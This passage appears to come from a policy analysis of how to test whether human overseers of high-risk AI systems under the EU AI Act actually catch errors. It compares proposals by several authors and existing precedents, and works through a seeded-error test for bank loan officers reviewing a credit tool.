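*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposes adding tests of human oversight to the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. The tests would establish whether people can judge the quality of the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest test would compare outcomes under human oversight with the outcomes if nobody had intervened. The reviewer in the earlier example would fail this test, because their interventions raised the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 570.

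In The Parliament Magazine, Walter calls for randomised controlled trials. A provider might randomly split 2,000 past loan files with known outcomes into two groups. The tool would decide the first group on its own, and trained officers would review its decisions on the second. Random assignment matters because officers who choose their own files might pick the easy ones.

In the policy brief, Walter proposes that the Act limit or prohibit human oversight where people make matters worse. In the article, he proposes keeping a system out of use in its current form where people cannot prevent its biases. An authority would first have to decide whether the system is acceptable without a reviewer. If it is, the law could drop the reviewer. Otherwise, it would have to bar the system. Walter does not want to abandon oversight altogether, and he would test whether feedback on past decisions helps.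 He expects feedback to work best where the algorithm, task, data and person stay the same.

Green would presume that human oversight is ineffective until a government agency shows otherwise. The agency would first have to justify, in a written report, using the algorithm at all. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they became. For other uses, the algorithm's proper role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous and open evaluation.

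| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; algorithm only if research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would have to run experiments. Green proposes starting with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit online, to find where the collaboration fails. The officials who will use the algorithm would then try it in a laboratory. The agency could adopt it only if the results suggested that it improved decisions and that people could do the oversight expected of them. After adoption, the agency would keep collecting data, for instance on whether overrides differ by race.

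The second stage is public approval. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the City Council votes after a public meeting. Green would extend that model to algorithms in local government. At the state and federal levels, he would use the procedure for making new regulations, in which agencies publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

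Green's approach holds agency leaders accountable for the decision to adopt a system, which neither a checklist nor a laboratory test does. However, a public vote is a poor test of whether overseers catch errors, since councillors could approve a popular system whose reviewers miss most of them. The approach also suits public bodies better than banks or employers, which have no elected council to vote on their systems.

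### Who should run the tests

A company that tests its own overseers has an interest in the result. Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, proposes "institutionalised distrust", an idea drawn from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that officials may fail or serve themselves, and by building in checks. Under his six principles, as the EDPS summarises them, an organisation should justify its use of a system in a detailed report, rotate or limit the terms of those in supervisory roles, involve several people in decisions, keep each body's mandate narrow, allow people to go to court, and publish how oversight works, including the results of empirical tests.

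The justification report and the published results would supply the evidence. The other principles mainly make it harder for one interested person to control that evidence. Laux accepts that the principles would not make AI systems risk-free. The EDPS warns that in an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system than an unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests first. Three reviewers with the same employer might therefore agree on a biased decision, so adding colleagues would not replace an outside tester.

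Langer and colleagues describe tests ranging from simple checklists to full experiments, in which overseers work with a system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and correct. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different kinds of explanation, to see which helps most. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists and running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer.

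It makes sense to use the checklist before the experiment. If the checklist shows that a reviewer has no authority to override the system, an experiment would waste money. According to the EDPS, advisers at Poland's employment service could formally override a profiling tool used between 2014 and 2019, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. An auditor could have found that out by asking. If every item passes, the experiment becomes worthwhile, because Autopilot would also have passed the checklist, so a pass doesn't prove that overseers catch errors.

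### What a log can prove

High-risk systems must record events automatically, but Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that ordinary logs cannot prove that overseers catch errors. His technical report concerns yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left an organisation or whether a human was able to intervene. A record is enough to answer such a question only if it links the recorded events to the relevant legal category and captures the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at that moment.

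A bank's log might show that the tool recommended a refusal at 14:03:07 and that an officer confirmed it at 14:03:19. To establish that she could have intervened, the log would also have to show that she had authority over this kind of refusal at the time, that the override function was available to her, and how long she had before the refusal took effect. Protecting the log against tampering would not add this information.

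Janssen claims only that these features are necessary. A record that has them may still be false or incomplete. He plans to give three panels of experts the same cases, each panel with a different kind of record, and says his criterion fails if experts with bare logs answer these questions as well as those with full records. He has not yet reported results, and the criterion remains a logical argument by a single author. Even a perfect record would show only that the officer could have stopped the refusal. A test is needed to find out whether she would have noticed a wrong one.

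### Tests already in use

Car-safety organisations test whether a Level 2 system keeps its driver involved. In March 2024 the IIHS, which US insurers fund, published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. It looked at whether a car monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalate and what it does if the driver ignores them. Of 14 systems, it rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

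Euro NCAP has graded assisted driving since 2020, with separate scores for how much the car helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged. In the first round, Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for driver engagement, and received only a "Moderate" grade. Weak engagement limits the credit a car can earn for technical ability, which makes sense because people get worse at supervising a machine as it improves. Euro NCAP publishes ratings for buyers and cannot stop a sale.

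The NTSB, which investigates US crashes, wants binding rules for driver monitoring. In 2020 it asked NHTSA to develop performance standards with SAE and then require systems to meet them. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) replaced that request with a more direct one. It asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to have a monitor that warns about short glances away that add up over time, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same direction, and issues alerts through more than one sense at intervals that minimize time with eyes off the road.

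The first two functions address the failures in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and a regulator could test them. Investigators already did this when they had a man hold a phone at the top of a Mach-E's steering wheel. But the NTSB's request set no minimum share of lapses that a monitor must detect. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require cars to record when Level 2 was available, when the car blocked its activation, and what alerts and faults occurred. NHTSA does not have to comply with either request.

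These precedents test the machine that watches the driver, but airports test the human screener. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fake weapons and other threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners examine. The fake threats appear at unpredictable times, and the screener learns immediately whether she found or missed each one. This gives the airport a record of her performance and gives her practice and a reason to stay alert.

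Unlike a loan officer checking a machine's conclusions, a screener looks for threats herself, but both must find something rare among many ordinary cases. Threat Image Projection shows that an organisation can insert false cases into real work without stopping it. Detecting inserted images is weaker evidence that a screener would detect real weapons, since a projected object may look subtly different from a solid one.

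### A seeded-error test for a credit tool

Suppose a bank wants to show that a loan officer catches more than 90% of its credit tool's errors. It creates files for fictitious applicants in which the tool's recommendation is wrong, mixes them into her normal work and counts how many she catches. Because the applicants do not exist, no one is harmed if she misses an error.

If her true detection rate were 90%, her chance of catching all of *n* such errors would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 29 errors (4.7%). An officer who catches all 29 has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, that her detection rate is above 90%. To show a rate above 99%, she would need to catch 299 in a row, because 0.99ⁿ first falls below 5% at *n* = 299.

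Good officers would often fail such a test. An officer whose true rate of catching errors is 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. The bank could allow one miss, but it would then need 46 errors for the same confidence. The threshold also need not be 90%. The clinicians in the knee-scan study caught about 67% of the AI's errors and still performed much better than the AI alone. If an officer catches 60 out of 100 seeded errors, her true rate probably lies between 50% and 69%, which may be enough if she seldom rejects correct recommendations.

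The bank also has to measure how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations. In the earlier example of a system that was wrong 2% of the time, she did more good than harm only if this false-alarm rate was below about 1.2%. To show that it was, the bank would have to test her on about 250 files whose recommendations it knew to be correct, and she would have to accept all of them. Someone would have to check those files thoroughly beforehand.

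Seeded errors must also be rare, because people are worse at finding rare things, as the laboratory study of road hazards found. If a fifth of the officer's files contained seeded errors, she would soon be more alert than in her ordinary work. If one file in 200 contained a seeded error, an officer with 400 files a day would see two a day. She would complete the 29-error test in 15 working days and the 299-error test in 150.

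Ten officers together could complete the longer test in 15 days, but their average could hide one who misses most errors. If nine of them caught 95% of errors and the tenth caught 45%, the team would still average 90%. An officer who catches the error in 29 files with an obviously misplaced decimal point may still miss another person's debts in an applicant's record. If the tool has five known ways of failing, showing a catch rate above 90% for each would take 145 errors.

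New Level 2 drivers come to trust the system more over time, which suggests that a single test result soon goes out of date. After the first test, the bank could seed ten errors a month and investigate whenever an officer missed two or more. If her detection rate had fallen to 60%, this rule would trigger an investigation in about 95% of months. If it had stayed at 95%, the rule would trigger a needless one in about 9% of months.

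The bank would have to report every test, including the failures. An officer whose true rate of catching errors is exactly 90% has about a 44% chance of passing the 29-error test at least once in 12 attempts, so a bank that could keep retesting without reporting its failures would often get its certificate by luck.

A test of someone who monitors a system without approving each decision should also measure how long she takes to respond. A waterworks could feed a false dose reading into a training copy of its control system and record how long the operator took to notice and correct the problem. She would pass if she corrected it before the contaminated water would have reached a home. Car manufacturers could insert steering errors in simulators and on test tracks, where it is safer than on public roads, and test drivers who have used the system for months.

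### Cost, realism and fairness

Langer and colleagues note that experiments need time, money and people trained in psychology or user research, but how much they need depends heavily on the method. To detect a fall in the rate of wrong decisions from 2% to 1.5%, a randomised trial needs about 10,800 files in each group at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, and someone has to establish the right answer for every file. A seeded-error test needs far fewer files because every planted file contains an error. At 72 seconds each, an officer would spend about six hours on 299 of them. Preparing convincing files would take more work, but a provider could do this once for all its customers. A randomised trial remains the better test of whether oversight improves decisions overall, so it suits widely sold systems whose mistakes cause serious harm.

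Results may not transfer to other settings. A bank, for example, may allow its officers much less time per file than the provider did in its test. The provider should therefore state the caseload at which it tested the tool, and the bank should run a smaller test of its own. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. A change in caseload seems at least as good a reason to repeat them.

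People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them, which could badly inflate the result of a one-day trial. In a seeded-error test, officers may know that some files contain planted errors but not which ones, so they have a reason to read every file. Planting errors also helps with the incentive problem that economists have identified. In the earlier example, the officer needed a reward of more than €3,333 for each error caught if the system was wrong 0.1% of the time. If the bank plants errors in 1% of files and rewards her for finding those, about €333 is enough, however accurate the system becomes.

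The benefit disappears if officers learn to recognise the planted files, perhaps because the fictitious applicants all have recent addresses. Managers might also use the scores to punish individuals, which would give officers reason to reject anything doubtful or to warn each other about planted files. The false-alarm rate should reveal the unnecessary rejections but would not reveal the warnings. The scores are also personal data about employees, so the bank needs a lawful basis for collecting them.

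Fairness is harder to test because, as Langer and colleagues note, it has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A tester cannot plant an "unfair" decision if reasonable people disagree about whether it is unfair. She can still plant clear violations, such as a refusal based openly on ethnic origin, or give officers pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's sex and see whether they treat the two alike. People need not agree on the right decision for the paired test to work, only that sex should not affect the loan. The paired files would miss subtler discrimination, such as a rule that disadvantages part-time workers, most of whom may be women. Finding that requires statistics on many decisions, which is part of what *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls the systemic layer of oversight, where people examine a system's behaviour over weeks instead of single outputs.

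Seeded errors also represent only failures that someone has already thought of. Banks could add real errors found through complaints and appeals, but passing the test will always be better evidence that people catch known faults than that they catch new ones.

Small firms have too few cases to complete such a test quickly on their own. A clinic that uses an AI tool on five scans a day and plants one error in every 200 would need 1,160 working days, or more than four years, to reach 29 planted errors. The tool's provider could instead combine results from many clinics, as long as it also looked for clinics that did much worse than the rest. A regulator or professional body could supply the test scans. A clear test might even help small firms, which Langer and colleagues expect to suffer most from uncertainty about what compliance requires.

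### What existing law could support

Some of this needs no new legislation. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. These could include the rate at which trained overseers detect errors. On the strict reading of Article 14, an authority could already ask a provider for such evidence. Under the GDPR, a seeded-error test would also help a firm show that its reviewers have real influence on decisions, which Uber failed to show in Amsterdam.

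Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to Green's written report. Before first using a system, public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score creditworthiness, must assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. They must notify the market surveillance authority of the result, but they don't need experimental evidence or public approval.

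| Proposal | What the AI Act already offers | What would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider tests overseers before sale | Testing duty (Article 9) and "effectively overseen" (Article 14) | An explicit duty, if courts require only a capability |
| Deployer tests overseers in use | Monitoring of the system (Article 26) | A duty to measure detection and false alarms, and to share the results |
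| Records show that a person could intervene | Automatic logs (Article 12) | Rules on what the logs must contain |
| Minimum detection rate | None | New rules for each kind of use |
| Public approval before adoption | Impact assessment (Article 27) | A new procedure for public bodies |
| Removal of reviewers who add errors | People must be able to oversee the system (Article 14) | An exception, unless someone still monitors the system |

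Requiring independent testing of most systems would also take an amendment. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, most providers assess their own high-risk systems, and the Act requires outside assessors only in very limited cases. A provider that tested its own overseers could choose easy errors and generous time limits. Requiring it to publish the types of error in the test files, the time allowed per file and all the results would be a cheaper safeguard than requiring an outside assessor for every product.

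The quickest way to require such proof from providers is through the harmonised standard on human oversight, which is still unfinished. It could specify how to run a seeded-error test and leave the required detection rate to sector rules, so that a cancer scanner and a tool for marking exams could have different thresholds. Providers that followed the standard would be presumed to comply. But the Act's harmonised standards mainly concern the provider's product, and a bank could buy a well-tested tool and still give its officers 72 seconds per file. That problem would come to light only if deployers had a duty to test their own staff under their own caseload, and the AI Act does not expressly impose one.
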